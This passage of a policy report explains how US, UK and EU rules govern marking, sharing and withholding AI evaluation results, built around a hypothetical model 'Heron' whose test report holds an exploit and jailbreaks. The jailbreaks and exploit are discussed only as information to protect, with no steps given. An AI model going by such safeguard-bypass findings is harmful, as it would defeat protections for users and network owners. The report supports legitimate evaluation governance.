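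The order applies only to information that the government owns, controls or produced, or that somebody produced for it. If Heron's developer discovers by itself that the model can break into power stations, the government can't classify that finding merely because it is frightening. If CAISI discovers the same thing in its own test, it can ask for classification. As with CUI, officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. They also may not classify it to restrain competition, which matters to a developer whose rivals' results are public.

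Every classified document shows its highest classification level at the top and bottom of each page. It also lists who classified it, the reason for classification and instructions for declassification. Each paragraph, table and heading must have its own mark, such as (S) for Secret or (U) for unclassified. This practice, called portion marking, is optional but encouraged for controlled unclassified information (CUI), unless the document also contains classified information, in which case the CUI paragraphs must be marked too.

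To read a classified document, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. The document must stay in approved storage or on an approved network. Most AI engineers have none of these. Classification protects page 14 better than any other marking would, but the maker of the file-transfer program can't read about the flaw in its own product until it finds somebody with a clearance.

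The classifier sets a date for declassification, normally within 10 years and at most 25. Holders of the document can challenge the decision, though this is more intimidating than challenging a CUI marking. The CIA's procedure, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires challengers to try the established channels between agencies first, and then to give their full name, agency and job title. Members of the public can request a declassification review of a document they have never seen if they describe it well enough for the agency to find it.

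### The Traffic Light Protocol

Incident-response teams needed something faster. When a bank finds an intruder in its network, it wants to warn others within hours, and it has no power to classify anything. Under TLP, whoever shares the information picks a colour. FIRST, an international association of such teams, maintains the standard, and FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* counts four labels plus a stricter form of one of them. In practice senders choose among five:

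- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only. In a meeting, that means the people present.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT may go to others in the recipient's organisation who need to know.
- TLP:AMBER may also go to the organisation's clients, if they need it to protect themselves.
- TLP:GREEN may go to anyone in the recipient's community, but not through public channels.
- TLP:CLEAR may go to anyone.

An organisation that receives an AMBER document may share it with its clients, meaning those who receive cybersecurity services from it, but not with the companies it hires. If a developer sends an agency an AMBER document, the agency therefore can't show it to its own security contractor without permission. But the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) allows a government cybersecurity team to pass AMBER information to "national security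 partner agencies" that need to know. A developer that wants its document to stay inside one agency can mark it AMBER+STRICT instead.

If the sender does not define the community that may read a GREEN document, the default is everyone in cyber defence, which is an unsuitable audience for a result about nerve agents.

TLP at least covers conversation, which NIST's standard CRADA does not. Speakers can announce a colour before they start. If they don't, CISA's guide tells listeners to assume TLP:CLEAR, so an engineer who forgets on a call may have given everyone permission to repeat what they heard.

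The Traffic Light Protocol isn't legally binding, and it requires no encryption, locked rooms or background checks. A recipient who wants to share more widely has to ask the sender. The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) says the US government follows the labels on cybersecurity information that people give it voluntarily, except where they conflict with law or policy, and gives trust as the reason. A team that ignores a RED label will probably not get another warning from the same source, and that threat has kept the scheme in use for about twenty years.

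### Company legends and foreign levels

Companies mark their documents "confidential", "proprietary" or "trade secret", but no official standard defines these words. The markings have force mainly when a contract refers to them. NIST's standard cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), for example, requires a notice on all proprietary information. A marking can't make public information secret, but even without a contract it helps show that the company took the reasonable steps to protect its secrets that trade-secret law requires.

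| Scheme | Who applies the marking | What binds the reader | Security it triggers | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUI | The designating agency, or a holder following its instructions | Federal rules for agencies, agreements for everyone else | Usually NIST SP 800-171 on a company's systems | A set date or event, or the agency's decision |
| US classified | Officials with classification authority | The executive order, a signed agreement and criminal law | Clearances, approved storage and networks | A set date or a review |
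| TLP | Anyone who shares information | Custom and the risk of losing access | None | The sender's permission |
| Company legend | The company | A contract or trade-secret law | Whatever the contract requires | The company's consent, or lawful publication |
| British levels | Whoever creates the government information | Official secrets law, staff rules and contracts | Stricter vetting and storage at each level | The originator's decision |
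| EU levels | The EU body or member state that creates the information | EU security rules and national law | Clearances from EU CONFIDENTIAL upwards | The originator's decision |

The government levels match only roughly:

| United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | TOP SECRET | TRÈS SECRET UE/EU TOP SECRET |
| Secret | SECRET | SECRET UE/EU SECRET |
| Confidential | No separate level since 2014 | CONFIDENTIEL UE/EU CONFIDENTIAL |
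| No classified level; CUI is the nearest | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, a marking within OFFICIAL | RESTREINT UE/EU RESTRICTED |
| Uncontrolled unclassified | OFFICIAL | Unclassified |

The lower rows cause most of the difficulty. EU RESTRICTED is a classified level and CUI is not, although the two often protect similar material. Britain's OFFICIAL covers nearly all routine government work, so readers can tell very little from the word alone about how sensitive a document is. "Confidential" on an American document might mean that a leak would damage national security, or only that a company's lawyer marked it that way.

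TLP is not in the table because its colours show who may read a document, not how much harm its disclosure could do. US-CERT, the government's cyber-response team before CISA existed, told users that TLP did not apply to classified information and was not a category of CUI. An agency that receives a developer's TLP:AMBER document may therefore have to follow both the TLP and CUI rules.

### Marking the Heron report

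Suppose that no official classifies any of the Heron report, and that its sensitive parts all qualify as CUI Basic. The agency could mark it like this, using attached lists because the standard limits fit the parties so badly:

| Pages | Portion marking | Developer's version | Contractor's version | UK AISI's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2, scores | (U) | Included | Included | Included |
| 3–4, access to Heron | (CUI//PROPIN//DL ONLY) | Included | With the developer's consent | Left out |
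| 5–7, training and filter | (CUI//PROPIN//DL ONLY) | Included | With the developer's consent | With the developer's consent |
| 8–11, test network | (CUI//PROPIN//DL ONLY) | Left out | Included | With the contractor's consent |
| 12–17, transcripts | (CUI//ISVI//DL ONLY) | Included, without the network details | Included | Included once US officials approve |
| 18–20, ways round the safeguards | (CUI//PROPIN//DL ONLY) | Included | Included | With the developer's consent |

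Pages 1 and 2, which make up the public version, are uncontrolled because no obvious law lets the agency restrict a score. The developer still gets its 30-day review under the CRADA, so the (U) marking does not let the agency publish them immediately.

The marking on pages 12 to 17 has the weakest legal basis. To use the ISVI category, the agency needs a legal authority that covers a flaw in a private company's program, and a lawyer might doubt that it has one. Without that authority, the pages are not CUI, however dangerous their contents are. The agency could then try to have them classified, but classification would cut off the developer's uncleared engineers from their own model's logs.

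Portion marking solves the problem of giving the whole report the same protection as page 14, but the banner partly brings it back. The banner has to cover all the CUI in the document and be identical on every page that contains any. Here it would read CUI//ISVI/PROPIN//DL ONLY on page 3 as well as page 14, without showing that the developer is on one distribution list and not on the other. The agency would do better to write the main report in two pages and put everything else in separate annexes. (Nobody should put a working login in a report in the first place.)

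The maker of the file-transfer program gets a one-page warning that describes the flaw but not Heron. Without an agreement, the agency can only encourage the company to protect the warning. TLP terms would help, since the company's security staff will know what AMBER+STRICT means and may never have heard of CUI. A strict reading of the CUI rule forbids agencies to put other markings on CUI, but the agency can put the AMBER+STRICT instruction in a covering letter. Once a fix is available, the agency can stop controlling the warning as CUI and publish a TLP:CLEAR notice to the program's users.

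### Over-marking

Officials may have to explain a leak if they mark a document too loosely, but they usually aren't criticized for marking one too strictly. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 111 classified documents from the office of the defense secretary. It questioned the classification of 29 of them (26%) and found at least one marking error in 92 (83%). The sample was small, not random, and is now twenty years old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to AI testing. But the documents came from an office with long experience in marking documents, which CAISI lacks. The Defense Department's volume of classified material is still growing, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

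People also can't tell what counts as CUI. An industry source told Starks that agencies do not always mark it clearly and that many contractors do not know what qualifies, "despite their best efforts". In *Federal acquisition rewrite leaves cybersecurity confusion unresolved*, Kyzer (2026) argues that contractors are still unsure what they must protect and who is supposed to identify it. Under the proposed contract clause, a contractor that finds apparently unmarked CUI would have to report it within 72 hours and treat it as CUI until an official decides. This precaution is sensible for one document, but applying it to thousands encourages everyone to mark more. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, asked the government to define objective signs that information is probably unmarked or mismarked CUI.

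In July 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for the power to withhold CUI from the public, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*. A needless CUI marking now mostly inconveniences people inside the system, but under the proposal it could also keep a defense record from the public. In AI testing, over-marking does the most harm when it restricts advice on fixes, because other developers could use that advice too.

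### What markings cannot control

TLP labels have no legal force, but their record suggests that concern for reputation works well in getting people to follow them if they expect to need each other again, as a developer and CAISI do. It works less well when someone would gain a lot by breaking the rule once, or when nobody would notice. For example, a developer that trains its next model on a secret test may get a better score and leave little evidence.

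All these schemes also restrict who may read a document much more than what the reader may do with it. An engineer could use TLP:RED test questions in a training run without showing them to another person. FIRST lets the sender add restrictions, which recipients must follow, and one of CISA's examples forbids a service provider from using the information for its other clients. "TLP:AMBER+STRICT, not for use in training" would therefore be a valid label today, though still not binding.

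Facts that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination. Suppose the agency publishes Heron's scores and mentions one unplanned flaw. The contractor advertises on its website a simulated network with realistic file-transfer software, and a week later the developer thanks a particular software company on its blog. None of these statements warrants a marking, but a criminal who reads all three can work out which program to study before its users have installed the repair. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new that meets the usual standard. That does not help here, because the facts have three owners and none of them had compiled the facts before the criminal did. Portion marking may make this problem more likely, since it encourages each owner to release everything that looks harmless by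 itself. The parties need to agree on a date before which none of them discusses the test.

It is unclear whether anybody uses or has proposed a marking scheme specifically for AI evaluations. The rules for CUI, classified information and TLP do not mention such evaluations, though CAISI's unpublished agreements could contain their own labels. A new scheme would mainly need an instruction on whether recipients may train models on the information. Even that may be unnecessary for CUI, because holders may use it only for a lawful government purpose, and a developer would struggle to argue that improving its next commercial model counts as one.

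## US law on what an agency may pass on or publish

Anyone can ask the agency for a copy of the Heron report, and the agency can't refuse just because the pages carry markings. It needs a legal ground for each part it withholds. American law protects company secrets and classified information well, but gives much less protection to dangerous information that is neither, such as the working attack on page 14.

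### The Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose, without legal authority, a company's confidential information learned through the job. Besides trade secrets, it covers a company's processes, operations, "style of work" and equipment, and figures such as its profits and spending. The maximum penalty is a fine and a year in prison, and anyone convicted must also lose the job.

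The Act binds federal employees and a few other groups it names, such as private-sector staff on a formal exchange with an agency. It does not name contractors' staff, so it does not cover Heron's security company or the staff of most national laboratories. Anyone who steals a trade secret commits a crime, but if a contractor's employee reveals one carelessly, the developer has to rely on whatever agreement that person or the contractor signed.

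Prosecutors must also prove that the employee knew a law, regulation or official agency policy forbade the disclosure, according to the Justice Department's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived manual for prosecutors. A tester who emails an unmarked description of Heron's filter to the wrong person might therefore escape conviction, and prosecutions are rare anyway.

The Supreme Court held in Chrysler v. Brown (1979) that a company cannot sue under the Act but may ask a court to stop an agency from unlawfully releasing the company's information. Such a lawsuit helps only if the company hears about the release beforehand, so it is no use after a leak.

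The main exception is for disclosures that the law authorises. The authority must come from a statute or from a regulation with a proper basis in one, not from an official's opinion that sharing would be helpful. The Act has no general exception for other agencies or foreign governments, so all parties benefit if the developer's agreement names the agencies that will see its secrets.

### The Freedom of Information Act

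FOIA applies to federal agencies, but not to Congress, the courts, or White House offices whose only job is to advise the President. If some of CAISI's officials move to the White House, as Reuters reported, FOIA might not cover what they write there, depending on which office they join. It would still cover copies held by the Commerce Department.

An agency has 20 working days to answer a request, but agencies often miss this deadline. The law does not fine an agency for withholding too much, but the requester can sue, and the agency then has to justify each refusal to a judge. The agency must release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Since 2016, it may withhold exempt information only if it foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits the release.

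Four of the nine exemptions matter most for AI testing.

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Judges may check whether officials followed the classification rules, though they usually defer to officials on what would harm national security. Officials can classify a document after someone has requested it, but only one document at a time and with a very senior official taking part.

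Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. That statute must either require the agency to withhold the information, leaving it no choice, or set particular criteria for withholding. If Congress passed the statute after October 2009, it must also cite this exemption. The CRADA law meets these conditions for a company's secrets.

Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person or company. For 45 years, courts usually asked whether releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store took in food stamps, and a grocers' association fought the release. The Court ruled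 6–3 for the grocers, holding that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether information can qualify without that assurance.

The new test favors developers. Heron's developer keeps its training methods private and has an assurance of confidentiality from the CRADA, so it doesn't have to show that a rival could profit from them. Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, wanted to keep some requirement of genuine harm. The 2016 rule on foreseeable harm may restore part of that requirement, but an agency can reply that the Trade Secrets Act prohibits the release anyway, and judges have disagreed about how much the rule adds.

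Exemption 4 gives weaker protection to an agency's own findings, because the agency did not obtain them from anyone else. A score for Heron's hacking ability can be confidential if the developer measures it and sends it in, but probably not if government staff run the same test, unless their score would reveal something the developer supplied. The closest precedent is Flyers Rights Education Fund v. FAA (2023), in which a passengers' group sought Boeing's documents on the repaired 737 MAX so that independent experts could check the repair. A federal appeals court let the aviation regulator withhold the documents, along with its own comments where they would reveal Boeing's information.

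Exemption 5 covers internal government documents that the agency could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit, including legal advice and discussion that comes before a decision. A draft in which two testers argue about what Heron's six successes mean would qualify, but plain facts usually don't. A hired consultant can count as part of the agency, so the security company's drafts may qualify too. The developer can't count as part of the agency because it has its own interests to defend. The Supreme Court made this distinction in 2001, when it ordered the release of letters that Native American tribes had sent to the Interior Department about their own water rights. If an agency sends pages 18 to 20 to Heron's developer, it will therefore have difficulty using Exemption 5 to withhold those pages.

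Many courts used to let agencies withhold documents under FOIA's Exemption 2 if the contents would help someone break the law. The Navy used the exemption to refuse a request for maps and data about explosives stored at a base in Washington State, but in Milner v. Department of the Navy (2011) the Supreme Court ruled that it covers only personnel matters. Since then, FOIA has had no general exemption for dangerous information. Agencies can still withhold some dangerous records as law-enforcement records, but CAISI is not a law-enforcement body.

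### What a marking does when somebody requests the document

Under these tests, a document's marking does not determine whether an agency can withhold it. A CUI banner shows that an official thought a law or policy allowed control of the information. When a request arrives, the agency has to find that law and show that it is also a ground for withholding under FOIA, and many of the laws behind CUI are not. TLP colours have no effect under FOIA. A Secret marking supports withholding only if the information meets the conditions for classification.

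A company's own legend has more effect than the others, though indirectly. It is evidence that the company treats the information as private, and it triggers Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in 1987. The order requires an agency to tell a company when somebody requests information that the company has marked as confidential, or whose release the agency thinks could cause substantial competitive harm. The company then gets a reasonable time to object. If the agency disagrees with the objection, it must explain why in writing and warn the company some days before the release, which gives the company enough time to go to court.

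The agency can skip the notice if it has already decided to refuse the request, if the information is already public, if a law other than FOIA requires the release, or if the company's marking is obviously frivolous. The order doesn't let the company block a release. It also protects only companies that submit information, so the maker of the file-transfer program would get no warning that a journalist had asked for page 14.

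Applied to the unclassified Heron report, the exemptions come out like this:

| Pages | Best ground for withholding | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2, scores | Exemption 5 for drafts, or the CRADA law | The final score is the agency's own finding, and hardly a trade secret |
| 3–4, access to Heron | Exemption 4, or the CRADA law | Almost none |
| 5–7, training and filter | Exemption 4, or the CRADA law | Anything the developer has already published |
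| 8–11, test network | Exemption 4, for the contractor | The contractor needs at least an implied assurance of privacy |
| 12–17, transcripts | CISA 2015, for the attack | The agency must show that somebody shared the flaw under that Act |
| 18–20, ways round the safeguards | Exemption 4, where they reveal how the filter works | The testers found these weaknesses themselves |

### What CISA 2015 protects

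The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives page 14 its best protection short of classification. (The Act is separate from the agency CISA, which has the same initials.) Congress wanted companies to warn each other and the government about attacks without fear of lawsuits, regulators or public-records requests. Sharing is voluntary, and the Act creates no duty to warn anyone.

The law applies to two kinds of information, which the U.S. Code (2024) defines. A "cyber threat indicator" is information "necessary to describe or identify" any item on a list that includes a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one, and a method of defeating a security control. A "defensive measure" is something applied to a computer system, such as a patch, that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability. The definition excludes measures that substantially harm other people's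 systems without their consent, so hacking back doesn't count.

The U.S. Code gives companies that share such information these protections:

- Courts must promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a private company for sharing or receiving it in accordance with the Act.
- Companies may exchange it with each other for cybersecurity purposes without breaking antitrust law, but they may not use the exchange to fix prices, divide up markets or swap plans about future competition.
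- The government must withhold it from the public, and officials have no discretion to release it under FOIA.
- Regulators may not use it against the lawful activities of a company, although it may inform new rules on cybersecurity.
- Sharing it with the government does not cost the company its trade-secret protection.

To get the first protection, the shield against lawsuits, a company that shares an indicator with the government normally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's process, by email, web form or automated feed. If Heron's developer sends the flaw straight to CAISI, which is in the Commerce Department, it may lose that shield. CISA (2024) notes in its guidance for companies that sharing can be lawful under the Act even where the shield does not apply. The developer can also write directly to the maker of the file-transfer program, since the shield covers sharing between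 private companies without a government portal.

The Act protects indicators from FOIA when somebody has shared them with the government. If CAISI's own staff found the flaw while running Heron, the Act probably gives them no ground for withholding it. If the contractor found the flaw and reported it, the agency has a better argument. Oddly, the law protects a dangerous fact less when the government discovers it, but Congress was trying to reassure companies and wasn't thinking about government laboratories.

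U.S. Code section 1507 preserves existing and future contracts, so a third-party evaluator that has promised a developer confidentiality can't rely on the Act to break that promise. Another clause in the U.S. Code strengthens the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), at least for companies, because a company that receives an indicator must obey any lawful restriction the sender placed on sharing or using it. A TLP label that forbids training on an indicator would presumably be such a restriction. The clause does not set a penalty for violating these restrictions.

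Officials may use what they receive only for listed purposes, mainly to protect computer systems, prevent specific threats of death or serious harm, and prosecute certain crimes. The list does not include attacking a foreign network, but under section 1507 the Act does not affect authorised intelligence activities. A company worried that the government might keep a reported flaw to use in attacks would want a clearer promise.

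### A software flaw, a hacking score and a jailbreak

The flaw in the file-transfer program easily fits the definition of an indicator, because it is a security vulnerability and the attack on page 14 is a method of exploiting it. The definition applies regardless of who found the flaw, so a model's discovery counts as much as a person's. The word "necessary" limits how much of the transcript the Act protects. To understand and repair the flaw, a programmer needs its description and probably the attack itself, but not five more pages of Heron trying passwords on a fictional company's printers.

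Heron's score of six out of ten does not fit the Act's list because it doesn't describe any particular weakness or method. The best argument for including it relies on the list's last item, "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat". That argument fails because the Act defines a threat as an action on or through a computer system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm one. A model's ability to take over a network is not an action, and the contractor authorised every attack in the test. The score isn't covered as harm caused by an incident either, because an incident has to occur without lawful authority. Two developers that compare unpublished hacking scores should therefore not count on the Act's antitrust protection, and an agency can't use the Act to hide a score.

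Jailbreaks, meaning ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, are harder to classify. Whether a jailbreak counts as a method of defeating a security control depends on which safeguard it defeats. Under the Act, a security control protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or the information in it. A jailbreak that makes Heron reveal another customer's files plainly defeats a security control. One that makes Heron explain how to produce a nerve agent probably falls outside the definition, because it endangers people without disrupting the computers or leaking data.

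Heron's actual jailbreaks, on pages 18 to 20, fall between these cases. The filter stops customers from using Heron to attack other people's networks. The definition refers to "an information system", which need not be the developer's own, so a lawyer could reasonably argue that a filter against hacking protects systems everywhere. An opponent would point out that the Act's definition of a threat excludes actions that only violate a consumer product's terms of service, and that many jailbreaks do nothing worse. The definition of a vulnerability has no such exclusion, which helps the developer. On balance, the two jailbreaks probably qualify, and the changes to the filter probably qualify as defensive measures. A developer with a lot at stake should still mark them as proprietary and not rely on the Act alone.

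### GOLD EAGLE

The government's new clearinghouse for software flaws, GOLD EAGLE, depends on these definitions. The White House (2026) launched it on 14 July under Executive Order 14409, which also set up the review of models before release. Treasury leads it, with CISA and the Defense Department. Developers and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. AI models now find flaws faster than programmers can deal with them, and the clearinghouse is meant to remove duplicate reports, confirm which flaws are real, and get the worst ones repaired first.

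The law firm K&L Gates describes two platforms in its analysis *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). GOLD EAGLE's platform collects reports generated with AI and passes selected ones to an older platform, VINCE, where the finder of a flaw, the software's maker and coordinators deal with it before it becomes public. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute hosts VINCE, and the agency CISA sponsors it. People can report flaws there anonymously, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. Passing the Heron flaw to VINCE would finally bring in the maker of the file-transfer program.

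K&L Gates warns companies not to assume that CISA 2015 covers their submissions. A court might not regard a university-run website as the federal government, and even if it did, a submission might still have to go through the official Homeland Security process to be covered. By late July the government had not published any confidentiality rules for the clearinghouse. The firm suggests that companies also consider the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme, a separate scheme that shields approved submissions from FOIA and regulators.

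The uncertainty is probably less serious for protection from lawsuits than for the other protections. If Carnegie Mellon counts as a private organisation, reporting a flaw to it is private sharing, which the Act shields from lawsuits without requiring an official portal. The bans on public release and regulatory use, however, apply only to information that reaches the government under the Act, so the company would want to confirm that they still apply when the university passes the report to Treasury.

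In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, called a confidential store of unrepaired flaws "a juicy target for adversaries", who would otherwise have to break into more than a thousand separate organisations to get the same flaws. Moussouris also doubted that the coordinators at Carnegie Mellon have enough analysts. If they don't, a flaw could wait there for weeks or months, and the law's strict secrecy would not help the flawed program's users in the meantime. On the day the clearinghouse launched, officials were still building a way to distribute flaws without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

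CISA 2015 lets the government withhold the flaws, but not a list of the companies participating in the clearinghouse or an explanation of the programme's legal basis. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) asks a court to order the release of both.

### Whether CISA 2015 is still in force

The Act is in force as of early December 2026 but expires at the end of 11 December unless Congress extends it again. Congress gave it ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025 as a government shutdown began. On 12 November 2025 Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025). A funding law in February extended it to September 2026, and a temporary funding law then extended it to 11 December, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing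 law*. The Act also lapsed briefly at other times during this period.

Another short extension looks likely. On 8 December the House introduced a bill to fund the government until 19 March 2027 that would also extend the Act (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026). The Trump administration wants a multi-year renewal, and banks and utilities want one until 2035. The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee and insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take over the Senate next year, which may make a longer renewal easier.

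The Act continues to protect information submitted before it lapses, such as a flaw that a company reports on 10 December. Information submitted during a lapse doesn't get this protection unless Congress makes the renewal retroactive.

It is hard to say how much damage a lapse does, because neither of the two accounts cited here measured how much information was shared. A senior CISA official said in autumn 2025 that sharing was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, concluded that sharing slowed but did not collapse. It cited a health-sector security group that saw companies become less willing to share, and a software industry official who reported that lawyers were joining more of the discussions. The CISA official had a reason to sound calm and was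 speaking only weeks into the lapse, while CNAS's sources were lobbying for renewal or had reason to want it.

At GOLD EAGLE's launch, a senior White House official told reporters that unless Congress renews the Act, "this effort is fundamentally challenged". That may overstate the risk, because Carnegie Mellon's coordinators have handled software flaws since 1988, 27 years before Congress passed the Act. But the companies with the most cautious lawyers would probably stop sharing first, including the large banks that Treasury most wants to involve.

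### California and New York

Laws in two states can require a developer to publish information that a federal agency has promised to keep secret, so both states let developers redact parts of what they publish.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Requiring them to keep it is sensible because the state's attorney general can later check whether a developer claimed a trade secret to hide an embarrassing test result. Violations can cost up to $1 million each.

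Developers must also report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These documents are exempt from the state's public-records law. The exemption is broader than FOIA's because nobody has to show that a given page contains a secret. The office may pass reports to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. FOIA then applies to the federal copy, so a federal agency may need a FOIA exemption to withhold a document that California exempts automatically.

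Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027 and allows developers to redact their published safety documents on grounds similar to California's. New York's general public-records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets whose release would cause substantial competitive injury, a test close to the one the Supreme Court dropped for FOIA. It also exempts information whose release would endanger the computer security of the company that shared it. That exemption should cover details of a jailbreak that exposes customers' files but may not cover details of one that produces chemical recipes, for the same reason as under CISA 2015.

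### Clauses in pending federal bills

Two proposals in Congress would change these rules. Neither is law.

Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, is broader. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release, and would fine those that don't at least $100,000 a day. The clause requiring this access has no confidentiality rule of its own. A 1959 law already lets the NSA withhold nearly anything about its activities, so the public would be unlikely to get the weights, but developers would still have to worry about where else in the government the weights might go.

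The bill would also create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST to decide which abilities make a model dangerous. Its meetings could be closed when they involve classified information, security flaws, threat information or companies' proprietary information. Some members would be experts who work with developers, so one company's expert could hear another company's secrets in a closed session. The bill requires clearances and a conflict-of-interest policy, but a clearance doesn't test whether someone can be trusted with a competitor's secrets. These experts would not be federal employees, so the Trade Secrets Act might not bind them.

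Warner's bill defines an AI security vulnerability to include attacks on a model's "safety, alignment, or access control mechanisms". This definition would cover the nerve-agent jailbreak that CISA 2015 probably misses. NIST would set up a way for companies and researchers to report AI incidents voluntarily, and would keep the identities and information of those affected confidential. A new law must cite FOIA's Exemption 3 to override FOIA, and the bill's reporting clause does not, so by itself the clause would leave NIST relying on Exemption 4. A company's incident report would often qualify for that exemption, but an academic's might not, because it may contain nothing commercial.

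*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta offered to a larger House bill in June, would let developers and other non-federal organisations exchange information with each other about serious AI security risks without breaking antitrust law. The listed risks include helping someone build a chemical or cyber weapon, so the amendment would cover Heron's hacking score and both kinds of jailbreak. It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment, and the Senate and the President would also have to agree.

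Latta's protection is weaker than CISA 2015's in one respect. A company accused of collusion would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only for security, and it would need internal controls to stop its sales staff from using what its safety staff had learned. The Attorney General or the Federal Trade Commission could ask a court to stop an exchange they considered anticompetitive.

But the amendment would go further than CISA 2015 by letting companies jointly delay a model's release, or limit its training, if they first gave written notice to the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission. CISA 2015 forbids exchanges about future competitive planning. Latta's list of forbidden conduct is similar but omits this item, presumably because a joint delay is a competitive plan. The notice would be exempt from FOIA, and the government would have no discretion to release it. Two developers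 could therefore agree to hold back a model because it was too dangerous and tell the government why, while customers and other developers would have to guess whether the reason was safety or a wish to avoid competing.

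## European Union and British rules on evaluation information

CAISI sees unreleased models because developers agree to show them. The European Union can order a developer to hand over documents or open its model for testing, and can fine it for refusing. Britain's institute depends on consent, like CAISI, but publishes much more about the American models it tests than CAISI does.

If Heron's developer wants to sell the model in the EU, it has to deal with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task). The strictest duties apply to developers of models "with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones.

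### From a request for documents to a test

The Office normally starts by asking for documents. Under *Article 91* of the Act, the Commission may request the technical documentation that developers already have to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. Each request must give its legal basis and purpose, list what the Commission wants, set a deadline, and state the fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer may answer through a lawyer but remains responsible for what the lawyer sends.

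The Office can also test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this if the documents were insufficient to judge compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. In the second case, the Office doesn't have to ask for documents first. In both cases, it must consult the AI Board, where every member state has a representative, so 27 governments may know about the test before it begins.

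Article 92 mentions access through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, gives the details. The Commission can demand the model's weights, its source code, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. It can ask for all the access that the developer's own employees have. It can also set minimum speeds, and the developer may not impose limits that materially impede the test. UK AISI and CAISI had none of these rights over Kimi K3.

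The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging of the testers' activity, as far as the test's integrity and confidentiality require. This keeps the test questions from the developer, which NIST's standard CRADA does not do. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a charity that campaigns on AI risks, supported this power in its April comments on the draft rules. However, developers use the same logs to notice intruders, so the Commission's login becomes more attractive to a thief when nobody at the company is monitoring it.

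Outside experts can run the test on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can pick them from the scientific panel or through an open call. It has to consider who owns and funds them, their earlier appointments by the Commission, and their contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, which is useful because people mostly learn to test advanced models by working with the companies that build them. The developer can object in writing to an expert but can't veto the choice.

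If Heron's security company signed its own contract with the developer to protect its test network, that contract would count against its independence in Europe.

### Who may read what the AI Office collects

Everyone involved in applying the Act, including national authorities and hired experts, has a duty of confidentiality. According to *Article 78*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the legal text, they must protect trade secrets and source code, the conduct of investigations, national security and classified information. They may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it once they no longer need it. The main exception comes from the EU's trade-secrets directive, which protects journalists and people who expose wrongdoing. The EU treaties add a duty of professional secrecy that continues after an official leaves the job.

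Members of the scientific panel who want documents from a developer must ask the Commission to request them. They must give reasons, and the information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's work.

If a national regulator investigating an AI system can't get the information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office under Article 75 of the Act. A Spanish regulator could do this, for example, when investigating a recruitment tool that another company built on Heron. The Office has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant, and the regulator then has the same duty of confidentiality as the Office. Authorities outside the EU can receive confidential information only if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate protection.

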